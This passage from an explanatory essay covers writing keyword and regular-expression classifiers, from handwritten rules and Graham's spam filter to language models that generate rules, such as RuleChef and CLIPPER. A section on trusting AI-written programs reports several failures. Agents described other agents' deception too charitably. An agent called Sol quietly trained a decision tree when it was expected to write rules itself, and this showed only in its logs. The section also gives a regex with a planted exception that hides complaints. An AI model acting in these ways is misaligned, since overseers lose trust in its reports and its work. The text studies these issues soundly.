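In a trial on tweets about Boston, King and colleagues removed the two most obvious keywords and ran the method once without human help. It suggested words such as "prayforboston", "victim" and "fbi". But it listed "tsarnaev", the bombers' surname, among the words indicating that a tweet was not about the Boston Marathon bombings, a mistake that anyone who had followed the news would catch.

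Westermann, Šavelka and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-Assisted Creation of Boolean Search Rules for Text Classification*, built a tool for the same purpose that works from labelled texts. It shows the most distinctive words for each label, runs a draft rule immediately, and lets the writer open the texts it misclassified. It also scores the rule on separate validation texts, and Westermann and colleagues stopped adding words when almost any addition lowered that score. One of their rules identifies the analysis section of a court opinion by the presence of "cannot", "apparent", "definition" or "prohibit". Someone working from memory would probably not have written this rule, which had an F1 of 0.85.

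### Stems, phrases, negation and exceptions

A writer can enter "refund", "refunds" and "refunded" separately, or enter the stem "refund" and match every word that begins with it. Salton (1986) lists such truncation and adding synonyms among the usual ways to raise recall. Short stems are risky because they can match unrelated uses of a word. For example, "charg" matches "charger" and "charging", but also "charge" in "Who is in charge?" Misspellings need entries too. Blair and Maron found relevant documents that contained "guage" and "flatening" where the searches had used the correct spellings.

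Phrases are more precise than single words. In *A Study Using n-gram Features for Text Categorization*, Fürnkranz (1998) removed very common words such as "the" and found that sequences of two or three words helped a rule-learning program most, while longer ones made it less accurate.

An exact phrase matches only one wording. Hayes and colleagues partly solved this by allowing gaps between words. One of their patterns for finding stories about company takeovers matches any form of "sell" followed by "company", "business" or "unit", with up to six words in between. It matches both "sell the ailing Seven-Up unit" and "sell its Seven-Up soft drink business", which would otherwise need separate entries.

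In a weighted list, a negated phrase can have its own entry. If "broken" adds 2 to the score, "not broken" can subtract 2, and the message "The charger is not broken" will score 0. "Nothing was broken" will still score 2 until someone adds that phrase as well.

Exceptions work in a similar way. Hayes and colleagues wanted "war" to count as a sign of conflict, but not in "ratings war". They also added a second stage to check whether a story that looks like war is really about something else. A report from Wimbledon described a "pitched battle", and the word "tennis" cancelled the label. But another story reported violent protests before the Asian Games in Seoul, so the rules let strong evidence of unrest override the sports exception. Each step is sensible, but a reader now has to follow an exception to an exception to work out why one story received its label.

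### Setting the weights and the threshold

Finely graded weights may not be worth the time. Hayes and colleagues gave each pattern a weight of 2 if it was a probable sign of the topic and 1 if it was a possible one. They tried several finer scales and found no significant advantage.

Dawes (1979) offers an explanation in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. Dawes compared ways of making predictions from numbers such as test scores and grades: expert judgement, weights chosen at random apart from their sign, equal weights, and weights fitted to data. The table gives the correlation between each set of predictions and the actual outcomes, where 1 is perfect.

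| What was predicted | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 graduate students | 0.33 and 0.37 (two groups of judges) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights predicted better than the judges every time and better than the fitted weights twice. Fitted weights did clearly better only in the study with 861 patients. In a small sample, fitting picks up chance patterns that don't recur, and Dawes reports that fitted weights need about 15 to 20 cases per predictor to do better than equal ones. By that rule, fitted weights for a list of 200 entries would need 3,000 to 4,000 labelled texts to do better, and probably more, because most words are rare.

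Moderate errors in the weights also do surprisingly little harm. If *X* and *Y* are unrelated predictors on the same scale, the scores *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* still have a correlation of 0.80, although one gives *Y* twice the weight of *X* and the other does the opposite. Choosing relevant predictors and getting their signs right matters much more. Dawes thinks that people are good at this but bad at combining the information.

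The argument carries over to word lists only in part. Dawes's judges had a short, fixed set of predictors, whereas a list writer has to find the predictors in the whole vocabulary, which King and colleagues' participants struggled to do. Dawes also put all the predictors on a common scale before weighting them equally. Equal weights on that scale give a word found in 1% of messages about four times the weight per occurrence of a word found in 25%. Errors in the weights tend to cancel out when many predictors contribute to each score, but a short customer message may contain only one listed word, whose weight then decides the outcome. For short texts, it is worth at least separating the words that should trigger a flag alone from those that should do so only alongside other listed words.

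The threshold should come from labelled texts. Suppose that a company scores 500 messages, 100 of them complaints, and counts the errors at three thresholds (these numbers are invented):

| Threshold | False alarms | Misses | Cost if both errors are equally bad | Cost if a miss is three times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 15 | 75 | 105 |
| 3 | 25 | 30 | 55 | 115 |
| 4 | 8 | 55 | 63 | 173 |

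If both errors are equally bad, the best threshold is 3. If ignoring a complaint is three times as bad as reading a harmless message, the best threshold is 2. Held-out texts are still needed for the final test.

One threshold may not suit texts of every length. Hayes and colleagues found that very short stories often used a topic's vocabulary only once or twice, so they made some thresholds depend on length. They found that this worked for metals, which have distinctive names, but did not expect it to work for takeovers, whose vocabulary includes common words such as "buy" and "sell".

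### Graham's spam filter: weights from counting

Graham spent about six months writing rules to recognise spam. The early ones worked well. Looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam, with 1.2% false alarms. The last few per cent were much harder to catch, and stricter rules flagged more legitimate mail. Graham then tried counting words in about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate messages, and this worked better straight away.

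Suppose that a word occurs *b* times in *B* spam messages and *g* times in *G* legitimate messages. Graham estimates the probability that a message containing the word is spam as

*p = (b/B) ÷ (b/B + 2g/G)*

The 2 makes false alarms less likely by counting every legitimate occurrence twice. Graham caps *b/B* and 2*g/G* at 1, keeps *p* between 0.01 and 0.99, and ignores words with *b* + 2*g* below 5. If a word occurs 300 times in 4,000 spam messages and 10 times in 4,000 legitimate ones, then *b/B* is 0.075, 2*g/G* is 0.005, and *p* is 0.075 ÷ 0.080, or about 0.94. A word new to the filter gets a *p* of 0.4.

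When a new message arrives, the filter takes the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

*P = p₁p₂…p₁₅ ÷ [p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅)]*

It treats the message as spam if *P* is above 0.9. The formula assumes that each word is independent evidence, which is rarely true. For example, "sir" and "madam" often appear together.

This looks quite different from a weighted word list, but it is nearly the same thing. If each word has the weight ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), where ln is the natural logarithm, then adding up the fifteen weights gives the same decisions, with a threshold of ln 9, or about 2.20. Graham shows the fifteen words for one unusual spam message, and six of them are in this table with their equivalent weights:

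| Word | Spam probability | Equivalent weight |
|---|---|---|
| madam | 0.99 | +4.60 |
| enter | 0.91 | +2.28 |
| valuable | 0.82 | +1.54 |
| very | 0.15 | −1.75 |
| sorry | 0.08 | −2.41 |
| shortest | 0.05 | −3.00 |

The fifteen weights add up to 2.23, so the filter only just caught the message. A reader can also see which words were misleading. Graham notes that "enter" usually came from unsubscribe instructions but was used innocently here. Someone could change its probability by hand, but the next recount would overwrite the change.

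Graham complained that nobody, not even the developer, knows what a point means in a filter such as SpamAssassin. Every number in Graham's table is an estimate that anyone can check against the mail. Counting also revealed words Graham hadn't thought of. The code for bright red text, "ff0000", was as strong a sign of spam as any pornographic word. The word "describe" occurred in none of the 4,000 spam messages.

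The filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and flagged no legitimate ones. These results come from one programmer's mail, in which words like "Lisp", a programming language, almost guaranteed that a message was legitimate. Graham considered this an advantage and wanted every user to have a personal table. He told Haskins in an interview that he had invented a version that worked well and was easy to build, not this kind of filter itself.

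### CONSTRUE and the cost of handwritten rules

The best-known handwritten text classifier is CONSTRUE, which the software company Carnegie Group built for the news agency Reuters around 1990. Reuters used it instead of human indexers for an online service of news by country. Sebastiani illustrates the type of rule CONSTRUE used with one that identifies stories about wheat. The rule accepts a story that contains "wheat" and any of "farm", "commodity" or "tonnes"; "bushels" and "export"; or "wheat" and "winter" but not "soft".

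CONSTRUE's developers reported a breakeven of 0.90, meaning precision and recall were both 90% at the setting where they were equal. According to Sebastiani, even the best learned classifiers of the late 1990s scored lower on Reuters news. But nobody had tested another classifier on the same stories, and it was unclear whether the developers had drawn them at random or used a favourable part of the collection. Like Yang, an earlier reviewer, Sebastiani therefore doubts that handwritten rules could reach this accuracy in general.

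The scores for Carnegie Group's earlier pilot, the system that Hayes and colleagues described, depended heavily on how its output was marked. On 500 new stories, the pilot averaged 84% recall and 72% precision against the indexers' labels. Those labels were inconsistent, so a colleague from outside the project reviewed each disagreement without knowing which labels were the computer's. Debatable cases counted in the system's favour. Both averages rose to 93%, and precision on shipping rose from 49% to 92%. Some correction was reasonable, but comparing the 93% with another system's uncorrected score would be misleading.

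The pilot's remaining mistakes were often ones that no human indexer would make. It assigned the metals category to a story about the Pope's visit to Colombia because the background paragraphs mentioned emerald mines, and the civil disorder category to a story about competition between makers of disposable nappies.

The rules for the pilot took about six person-months and covered 6 of the 72 topics that the indexers used. At the same rate, all 72 would have taken six person-years, though reusing patterns might have sped up later topics. *Automated Learning of Decision Rules for Text Categorization* (Apté, Damerau and Weiss, 1994) reports that successful handwritten systems had required "many man-years" of work. According to Riloff and Lehnert (1994), experts also had to repeat the whole process for each new subject area. *Inductive Learning Algorithms and Representations for Text Categorization*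 (Dumais and colleagues, 1998) adds that such rules were hard to change. King and colleagues, by contrast, praise keyword lists because people can fix them easily. Both views seem right, since adding a word to a flat list is much simpler than changing one of several interlocking exceptions.

Learned methods displaced handwritten rules during the 1990s, at least in research, mainly because they saved this labour. Organisations such as Reuters already had thousands of stories that people had labelled in the course of their work. Where no labels existed, Sebastiani argues, it was still easier for an expert to pick out examples of a category than to describe what the examples had in common. When the categories changed, the experts could label new examples and rerun the same program.

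Some early learned classifiers were readable. Apté, Damerau and Weiss had a program learn rules in the same form that people had been writing, and raised the best breakeven for a learned classifier on a standard Reuters test from 67% to 80.5%. By the early 2000s, Lewis and Schütze reported in *Text Categorization and Analysis* that learning from labelled examples was at least as good as having experts write the rules. They still thought word-based filters were fairly well suited to pornography, which can be identified by 40 or 50 mostly unambiguous words, but much less suited to hate speech, where a person may have to read several sentences to be sure.

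Westermann and colleagues provide a more recent comparison, using legal rules. They used only 20% of each dataset to write or learn the rules and 10% to check them, which should have favoured human knowledge. The table gives the average F1 on the remaining 70%. The last column gives the best score from three learned models that are harder to read, which slightly overstates their performance.

| Task | Handwritten rules | Learned rules | Best harder-to-read model |
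|---|---|---|---|
| Roles of sentences in veterans' appeals | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Sections of court opinions | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Security measures in trade-secret cases | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Usefulness of sentences for interpreting a law | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The handwritten rules did slightly worse than the learned rules on every task. Their average precision was higher each time but their average recall was lower, even though the writers could see statistics on which words mattered. On the trade-secret cases, the handwritten rules found 61% of the cases with security measures, while the learned rules found 97%. As with the lawyers' searches in 1985, most of what the handwritten rules flagged was correct, and their main weakness was that they left out relevant words.

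## Having a language model write the rules

People who write rules by hand leave out relevant words, and the work takes months. Language models can help with both problems, since they can list dozens of ways to say that a charger has stopped working and can write a regular expression in seconds. A developer can show a language model some labelled texts and have it write the classifier. The finished rules then run without the model, on an ordinary computer and at almost no cost.

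### The loop

Asking for the whole classifier at once is the obvious approach, but it tends to work less well than building it up in rounds. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, compared the two on tables of data. With 1,200 labelled examples, classifiers written in one go were wrong 24.8% of the time, and classifiers written one rule at a time 22.4%. A typical system works in rounds like this:

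1. The language model reads a description of the task and some labelled texts, then drafts patterns for each label.
2. An ordinary program runs the patterns on labelled texts and compares the results with the labels.
3. The program groups the false alarms and misses, and picks a sample from the groups.
4. The language model reads the sample alongside the current rules and proposes additions, changes or deletions.
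5. The program runs the changed rules on labelled texts set aside for checking, and keeps the change only if the results there are no worse.

Steps 2 to 5 then repeat. Suppose the first draft for the company that wants complaints about broken chargers, but not broken boxes, includes `\bbroken\b`, which matches the word "broken" anywhere. It wrongly flags "The charger was fine but the box was broken." The model might replace it with `\bcharger\b.{0,20}\bbroken\b`, which matches "charger" followed by "broken" with at most 20 characters in between. This removes the false alarm and still catches "The box was fine but the charger was broken." But the new pattern misses "It arrived broken" and still wrongly flags "The charger's box was broken." Deciding whether the change was worth making requires counting each pattern's errors on labelled texts.

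The texts in step 5 help decide which rules survive, so the final test needs separate held-out texts.

Some systems use a language model to apply the rules as well as write them. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026), the rules are plain-English statements about a text, and a language model judges whether each statement is true of it. A simple, readable classifier then combines the answers. People who can't read regular expressions can read these statements, but any mistake the language model makes in judging them becomes an input to the classifier.

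### RuleChef on court decisions

RuleChef, an open-source program from July 2026, follows the loop closely. Its developers tested it mainly on court decisions, where the task was to find passages that could identify someone and label each by type, such as date, person or case number. Precision and recall here are calculated over passages, not whole texts.

A set of 22 rules reached a precision of 0.738 and a recall of 0.719. A fine-tuned Longformer, a neural network for long documents, reached 0.836 and 0.919. The rules therefore missed 28% of the passages, while the network missed 8%. Anyone who wants to publish the decisions without exposing the people in them would have to use the network, and probably check its output too.

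The rules themselves are easy to follow. This table shows some of them, with their results on the texts used for development:

| What the rule matches | Matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| A day followed by the name of a month | 362 | 0.95 |
| "Mr", "Mrs", "Dr" or "Justice" before a capital letter | 69 | 0.93 |
| "no." followed by a number such as 1432/03 | 22 | 0.86 |
| "lives in" or "resides in" before a capital letter | 12 | 1.00 |
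| Names from a list of institutions, such as "House of Lords" | 30 | 0.47 |
| Initials with full stops | 17 | 0.35 |

The list of institutions did badly because it also contained words like "Parliament" on their own. The rule for initials also matched ordinary abbreviations. Most of the good rules rely on a fixed format or on a giveaway phrase next to the passage.

The developers divided the categories into those with a regular format, such as dates, and those that depend more on meaning. Dates reached an F1 of 85.1 on a scale of 0 to 100. Demographic details, such as job titles and ethnicity, can take almost any form and reached only 40.4. A regular format makes good rules possible but doesn't guarantee them. In the same set of rules, quantities reached only 5.7 because their rule also matched case numbers.

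An ablation study, which compares versions of a system with different parts switched on, tested several features of RuleChef. Two were introducing the training texts gradually and accepting a change only if it improved the overall results. A third was a "coordinator", a language model that reads the scores after each round, advises on what to fix next, and merges or removes weak rules. The version without the coordinator had 36 patterns. With it, 21 remained after three rounds and 9 after eight. Those 9 patterns gave the best results on the meaning-based categories and came within 2 points of the best on the fixed-format ones.

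That 2-point gap may be random variation between runs. The developers ran most configurations once, and when they repeated some of them, F1 varied by about 3 points even on the fixed-format categories. On this evidence, cutting the list by three quarters made it easier to read and reduced accuracy little, if at all.

### Three sentences of feedback

Because people can read the rules, they can also say what is wrong with them. RuleChef's developers wrote one sentence of criticism for each of three faulty rules. For the quantities rule, they told the model never to match case numbers like "1432/03". They also criticized the rule for codes, which missed some application numbers, and the rule for initials. RuleChef then ran one round of repair, which took 92 seconds and two calls to the language model.

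| Category | Criticised? | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities (QUANTITY) | Yes | 5.7 | 35.6 |
| Codes (CODE) | Yes | 45.4 | 48.8 |
| People (PERSON) | Yes | 53.4 | 54.0 |
| Dates (DATETIME) | No | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| Demographic details (DEM) | No | 40.4 | 37.7 |

One sentence made the quantities rule six times as good, though 35.6 is still poor. The other two sentences achieved much less.

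Results for demographic details got worse, although nobody had criticised them. The rules always give the same output on the same texts, so the drop must come from a change made during the repair. RuleChef instructs the model to leave unrelated behaviour alone, but nothing stops it from rewriting a working rule. Rules can also interfere with each other. When two rules match the same passage, the one with the higher priority takes precedence, so changing a rule for codes could alter the result for a job title.

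Someone who edits an entry by hand knows what changed, but someone who sends a sentence of feedback to a language model has to compare the old and new rules to find out. They should also check the scores for each category separately, because a large gain on quantities could hide a small loss elsewhere in the overall score. It's unclear whether a second repair with the same three sentences would produce similar changes, since every change in the table except the one for quantities is about as small as the variation between runs.

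### Sorting bank customers' questions

RuleChef's other test is closer to the complaint list. It uses 5 of the 77 categories in Banking77, the collection of bank customers' questions that Deußer and colleagues gave to Jev. There are 200 test questions, 40 from each category:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model directly | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| DeBERTa, a neural network, without labelled examples | 96.5% | 96.5% |
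| Logistic regression on a neural network's output | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| RuleChef, 126 rules | 97.6% | 61.0% |

RuleChef's rules labelled 125 of the 200 questions, 122 of them correctly, and left the other 75 unlabelled. Like the handwritten legal rules, they were precise but missed many cases.

That is partly by design. RuleChef instructs the language model to prefer a rule with ten correct matches to one with a hundred matches, 20 of them wrong. This might suit a bank that passes unlabelled questions to a person. But the second rule correctly matches 80 questions and the first only 10, so a company that loses more from an ignored complaint than from a false alarm should prefer the second, and would have to rewrite the instructions.

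RuleChef's *Benchmarks* gives results by category for an earlier run on the same five categories. Its 108 rules found 95% of the questions about exchange rates but only 22% of those about payments to someone the bank won't allow. Nearly everyone who asks about exchange rates uses the words "exchange rate", while people describe a blocked payment in many ways. Learning the rules took about 144 seconds, and labelling each question then took 0.19 milliseconds. The model drafted its rules from 25 labelled questions, but later rounds used about 660 more, so the run hardly tested learning from a few examples.

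All 121 labels that the rules assigned in that run were correct, but this doesn't support RuleChef's conclusion that rules "never give wrong answers". A classifier with a true error rate of 2.5% would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 121 right, and the 126 rules in the later run made three mistakes.

The test also makes mistakes unusually hard to make, because it leaves out the other 72 categories. One of the published patterns is meant to catch questions about the delivery of a new card:

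`(?i)\b(?:track|delivery|status|arrival|come|received).*\bcard\b`

The rule matches any message in which "received", or one of the other five words, comes before "card", so it would classify "I received a refund on my card" as a question about delivery. The 200 messages included none like this, but a real bank gets many.

RuleChef can also learn from another model's answers, without labels from people. After 50 answers from a prompted language model, it had written 40 rules, which covered about half of the test questions with a precision of 96%.

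### One rule at a time

Kumar and colleagues built a system of their own, CLIPPER, which divides the work differently. The language model writes one rule per round, and an ordinary program does all the counting. The program gives every labelled text an importance, with the importances adding up to 1. After the model proposes a rule, the program finds *p*, the total importance of the complaints that the rule matches, and *q*, the total importance of the other texts that it matches. The rule's weight is

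*α* = ½ ln[(*p* + *ε*) ÷ (*q* + *ε*)]

where *ε* is 1 divided by twice the number of texts, which keeps the formula from dividing by zero. Suppose that there are 200 texts of equal importance, and a rule matches 40 complaints and 2 other texts. Then *p* is 0.20, *q* is 0.01, *ε* is 0.0025, and *α* is ½ ln(0.2025 ÷ 0.0125), or about 1.39.

The program then divides the importance of the 40 complaints by about four, multiplies that of the 2 false alarms by about four, and rescales all the importances to add up to 1. It uses them to draw the next sample for the language model, so the sample consists mostly of texts that the existing rules get wrong. The program discards any rule that separates the complaints from the rest too poorly. To classify a new message, it adds up the weights of the rules that match, plus a constant. The result is a weighted word list whose entries are patterns and whose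 weights come from counting, as in Graham's spam filter.

The counting is better done outside the language model. When Kumar and colleagues put 200 or 400 examples in each prompt instead of 100, the rules got slightly worse, apparently because the model they used is bad at estimating statistics from long samples.

They also reran RuleChef on the five banking categories, using its own script and the same language model as CLIPPER (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is small and cheap). They used ten samples of training questions at each size and assigned the most common category when no RuleChef rule matched. With 200 training questions, RuleChef's labels were wrong 39.7% of the time and CLIPPER's 8.0%. CLIPPER did better in all 50 runs, with at most 30 rules. RuleChef's rules labelled only about half of the questions because, after the first few rounds, RuleChef usually replaced them with one broad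 pattern per category.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to RuleChef, which is designed to abstain when uncertain and whose developers used a different model. Still, it shows that short lists of readable rules can come fairly close to the 95% accuracy of logistic regression on this task. RuleChef's low recall came mostly from its method.

Kumar and colleagues also tested CLIPPER on five tasks with two labels. They compared it with SLIPPER, an older program that builds rules in the same way but finds them by searching through the words in the training texts. This table gives the percentage of test texts that each got wrong after learning from 750 labelled texts:

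| Task | Rules by a language model | Rules by search |
|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Spam comments on YouTube | 8.3% | 34.0% |
| Sentences from Amazon reviews | 19.2% | 29.0% |
| Sentences from Yelp reviews | 19.6% | 28.8% |
| Sentences from IMDb reviews | 24.8% | 34.7% |

The language model wrote better rules on every task, but a quarter of its labels for film-review sentences were still wrong, compared with half for guessing. Spam is much easier, and so were dates in the court decisions.

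In this table, CLIPPER could use any pattern, while SLIPPER could test only for single words. When both could test only for words, CLIPPER's average error was still 16.4%, against 26.0% for SLIPPER. Kumar and colleagues think this is because a language model has already learned what words mean. A search program can use "refund" only if it appears in enough labelled texts, but a language model given "refund" can add "reimbursement" without an example of it.

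The model may have seen these older collections in training, so Kumar and colleagues added a sixth task, deciding whether an economics paper uses machine learning. The labels for this task appeared only after the model's training ended. CLIPPER with free use of patterns again did best, with an error of 6.9% to SLIPPER's 8.4%. But when both could test only for words, CLIPPER did slightly worse than SLIPPER, with an error of 9.0%. Some of CLIPPER's large lead on the older collections may therefore come from the model having seen them before, though one new dataset isn't enough to be sure.

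### Fifteen hundred patterns for Parliament

mySociety's *Using LLMs to write text classification rules* describes an experiment from August 2025 that produced a much longer list. mySociety, a British charity that publishes parliamentary data, wanted to label early day motions by subject. These are draft motions that members of Parliament sign to show support for a cause, and mySociety wanted to know which members cared about the environment. Paying an AI company to label every new motion would have meant a permanent cost and a permanent dependence, so it used an OpenAI model to label 2,000 motions and then to write rules that reproduced the labels.

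The system, whose working title was RuleBox, used half of the motions to write the rules. For each missing label, the model wrote a new pattern, and tried again if the pattern didn't match the intended motion. For each wrong label, the model adjusted the patterns responsible. A rule could require all of its patterns to match or only one, and could have exceptions that cancelled it. The loop ran until the rules made no mistakes on the 1,000 training motions.

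In the first attempt, the model got stuck writing rules that were too general, narrowing them, and starting again. mySociety cut the categories to a few, got those working, then expanded to eight that seemed suited to keywords. The finished classifier had 1,500 regular expressions.

On the other 1,000 motions, the rules assigned 230 correct labels and 41 wrong ones, and missed 73, for a precision of about 85% and a recall of about 76%. The rules assigned no label to 808 motions. mySociety found most of the 41 wrong labels defensible because the motions did mention the environment, though only as one item in a longer list. It was more concerned about the 73 missed labels, 33 of which were environmental.

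These figures measure agreement with the OpenAI model. Nobody labelled the motions by hand, so a rule that made the same mistake as the model counts as correct.

The loop also had no check like step 5, so it kept every change that fixed a training motion, whether or not the change helped on other motions. The second half of the collection contained 303 labels. If the first half had a similar number, the model wrote about five patterns for every label it had to reproduce. With so many patterns, a perfect score on the training motions means very little, and many of the patterns probably fit only one motion.

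Reading 1,500 patterns once, at one minute each, would take 25 hours, so it's unclear who can still read them all. As with any long list, tracing one motion's label is still easy, but editing is harder. Each category has almost 190 patterns on average, so deleting a bad one may change nothing, because another pattern matches the same motions.

The program runs quickly despite its length. After mySociety had a language model translate it into Rust, a faster programming language, labelling 13,000 motions took 4 seconds instead of 2 minutes.

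Software can also help a human reader choose which rules to check. RuleChef's *Evaluation & Feedback* explains how to get a count of right and wrong matches for each rule, with examples, and a list of rules that never match anything. Someone with RuleBox's 1,500 patterns and a similar tool could start with the fifty that cause the most false alarms. Patterns that match nothing in the labelled texts would still be a problem, because there would be no results from which to judge how they will perform on next year's motions.

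### Trusting the program without trusting its author

Some people who work on AI safety hope to use this approach for much more than sorting texts. They suggest having an opaque model write a readable program, checking the program, and using its answers instead of the model's. They point out that anyone who can check a mathematical proof can trust it without trusting the mathematician. Much of what people want from AI is more like a chess move, because a weak player can't tell whether the move is good and has to trust whoever chose it.

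For example, nobody can test a language model on every possible medical question to make sure it never recommends homeopathy. But if the model instead writes explicit rules for giving medical advice, a reviewer may be able to prove that no input leads to that recommendation.

This argument is correct but incomplete for short word lists. Anyone who reads the five-entry complaint list can see that a message with none of the five words scores 0 and passes, whether a person or a language model wrote the list. But reading the list doesn't show whether its labels will be correct. The pattern for "charger" and "broken" is clear, yet it mislabels the message about the charger's box. Finding such mistakes requires texts labelled by someone the reviewer trusts, so it matters that mySociety's labels came from a model.

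Kumar and colleagues cite a small example of this from 2026, when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. METR's researchers worked with AI agents to write simple regular expressions for classifying messages. The agents could have classified the messages directly, but elsewhere in the investigation the researchers found that agents tended to describe other agents' deceptive behaviour too charitably. A regular expression may miss messages, but a person can read it and see what it matches.

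A 2024 proposal called *constructability* would extend this to whole AI systems. Instead of training large neural networks, developers would have language models write ordinary code, one feature or correction at a time. People and automatic tests would check each change before it was added. The proposal's best precedent is Stockfish, a chess program that was far better than any human before it first used a neural network in 2020. Its rating rose by more than 700 points while its code stayed about the same length.

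The proposal also has a prototype, which recognises one kind of flower in photographs. To find flower heads, it combines a small network trained to detect petals with another trained to detect the disk in the middle of a flower. This worked about 85% of the time. The full prototype was right on 76% of a set in which half of the pictures showed the flower. An ordinary trained network of similar size was right on 92%, so the prototype made three times as many mistakes. Because the prototype's parts were also neural networks, though tiny, its results are little evidence of whether plain code could recognise a flower.

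One objection critics raise is that readable code can hide faults. Programmers in the Underhanded C Contest compete to write code that looks innocent but does something malicious. Some of their entries could pass for honest mistakes, so a reviewer who wants to catch every planted fault has to be able to catch every bug. A partial answer is to limit what the code may contain. For instance, a coding standard at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory requires a fixed limit on how many times a loop can run and forbids functions that call themselves.

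A list of regular expressions can do far less than that, since it only matches text and assigns labels, but it can still contain a hidden fault. The pattern `^(?!.*X200).*\bbroken\b` matches a message with the word "broken" unless the message also mentions "X200". If the X200 is a charger and the company would rather not see complaints about it, this exception keeps the pattern from matching them. A careful reader would notice the exception in a list of 22 rules but might well miss it in a list of 1,500.

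Reading a program also doesn't show where it came from. Kumar and colleagues gave several coding agents 250 examples and asked each for a short, readable set of if/then rules. In 10 of its 24 runs, Sol, an OpenAI model, installed machine-learning software. In one of these, it trained a decision tree and copied it out as ordinary rules. When the researchers repeated the 24 runs and forbade this, Sol's average error on the seven main datasets rose from 20.7% to 22.9%. The copied rules were as readable as any others and more accurate, so a user might not mind. But Kumar and colleagues had intended the agent to work out the rules itself, and they could tell only from the logs that it hadn't.

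The size of the program is a more serious obstacle. The constructability proposal puts macOS, Apple's operating system, at 100 million lines of code, and argues that a program of that size could hold as many concepts as a person learns in 20 years. A reviewer who read one line per second for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would take almost fourteen years to finish. The proposal recommends building the system from separate parts, testing each part heavily, and having AI systems help with the review. It cites SQLite, a widely used database program with 590 lines of tests for every line of code. Such tests make software more reliable, but if an AI system writes the tests and reviews the code, the people relying on the program have to trust that system instead of the author.

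The last objection is that some tasks may have no readable solution. Strong chess programs judge positions partly by features that help them win, though nobody can say why. Sentiment may have too many edge cases for any set of rules to cover. Defenders reply that people often follow advice that "usually works", such as starting a maze from the end, and that a program made of such rules is fine as long as each rule makes sense. They would also accept a program that is only partly readable. And they argue that if no readable program for a task can exist, nobody will ever fully explain a neural network that does the task either, because a full explanation would amount to such a program. Even if they are right, both approaches would still fail on such a task.

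In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, Warczyński, Lango and Dušek had a language model write a Python program that turns structured facts into sentences. The program scored better on two automatic measures of text quality than language models prompted to write the sentences directly. It also invented fewer facts than BART, a neural network fine-tuned for the job. The task is fairly regular, more like finding dates in a court decision than judging a film review.

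## Tracing errors to entries in the list

A weighted word list scores a text by adding the weights of the entries that appear in it, so anyone who finds a false alarm can see which entries produced it. Misses are harder to trace because a missed text may contain no entries.

### Contributions and rankings

An entry's contribution to a text's score is its weight times the number of times it occurs, *wᵢ · cᵢ(x)*. Suppose the complaint list flags an automatic computer message, "Status critical. Backup status critical." Of the list's five entries, only "critical" occurs in the message. It occurs twice and has a weight of +2, so it contributes 4, which is above the threshold of 3. Whoever gave the word a positive weight was presumably thinking of customers who are critical of a product, but in a computer alert it means "urgent".

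One false alarm is a weak case against an entry, so it's better to collect all the false alarms and count how many each entry caused. Suppose that the company receives 10,000 messages in a month. The list flags 500, and the staff who read those 500 find 350 complaints and 150 false alarms. The counts might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Entry | False alarms containing it | False alarms that depend on it | Correct flags that depend on it |
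|---|---|---|---|
| critical | 90 | 90 | 25 |
| terrible | 40 | 40 | 230 |
| broken | 38 | 28 | 105 |
| refund | 32 | 32 | 105 |

A flag depends on an entry if the score would fall below 3 without it. The first column of numbers adds up to more than 150 because some messages contain two entries. "Thanks" is missing because a negative weight can't cause a false alarm.

"Critical" is the worst entry, since 90 false alarms depend on it and only 25 correct flags do. "Terrible" comes second in false alarms, but the list would lose 230 correct flags without it, so ranking entries by false alarms alone would make it look much worse than it is. Ten of the false alarms containing "broken" also contain "terrible", which would flag them on its own.

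Software can show in the text itself what contributed to a classification. Entropic Thoughts' *Better AI code comment detector*, a 2026 blog post, introduces a web page that classifies code comments as written by a person or a language model. Clicking on any part of a comment shows the features the classifier found there and how much each contributed to the result. In tests on an equal mix of human and AI comments, the detector was right 77% of the time. It caught 80% of the AI comments and wrongly flagged 27% of the human ones. On a smaller set of real-world comments, it was right 88% of the time.

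If language models wrote only one comment in ten, instead of half, about three quarters of the flagged comments would be written by people at the first set of error rates.

The contributions of the detector's features are also harder to judge than those of words in a list. Many of the features are sequences of characters or parts of speech, such as a plural noun followed by a verb. It is easy to see that "critical" means something different in a server alert, but few people could say whether a particular sequence of nouns and verbs should count as a sign of AI writing.

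### One pager on September 11, 2001

The word "critical" spoiled a published study in much the same way. In 2010, the psychologists Mitja Back, Albrecht Küfner and Boris Egloff analysed pager messages from September 11, 2001. WikiLeaks had published about 573,000 of them, sent to more than 85,000 pagers. The researchers used LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program with ready-made word lists, to measure how often words for sadness, anxiety and anger occurred through the day.

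*Sadness, fear, anger* (2010), from Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, reported no lasting rise in sadness or anxiety, but anger climbed steadily and was almost ten times as high at the end of the day as at the beginning. The university suggested in its announcement that this rise helped explain the discrimination and confrontational politics that followed the attacks.

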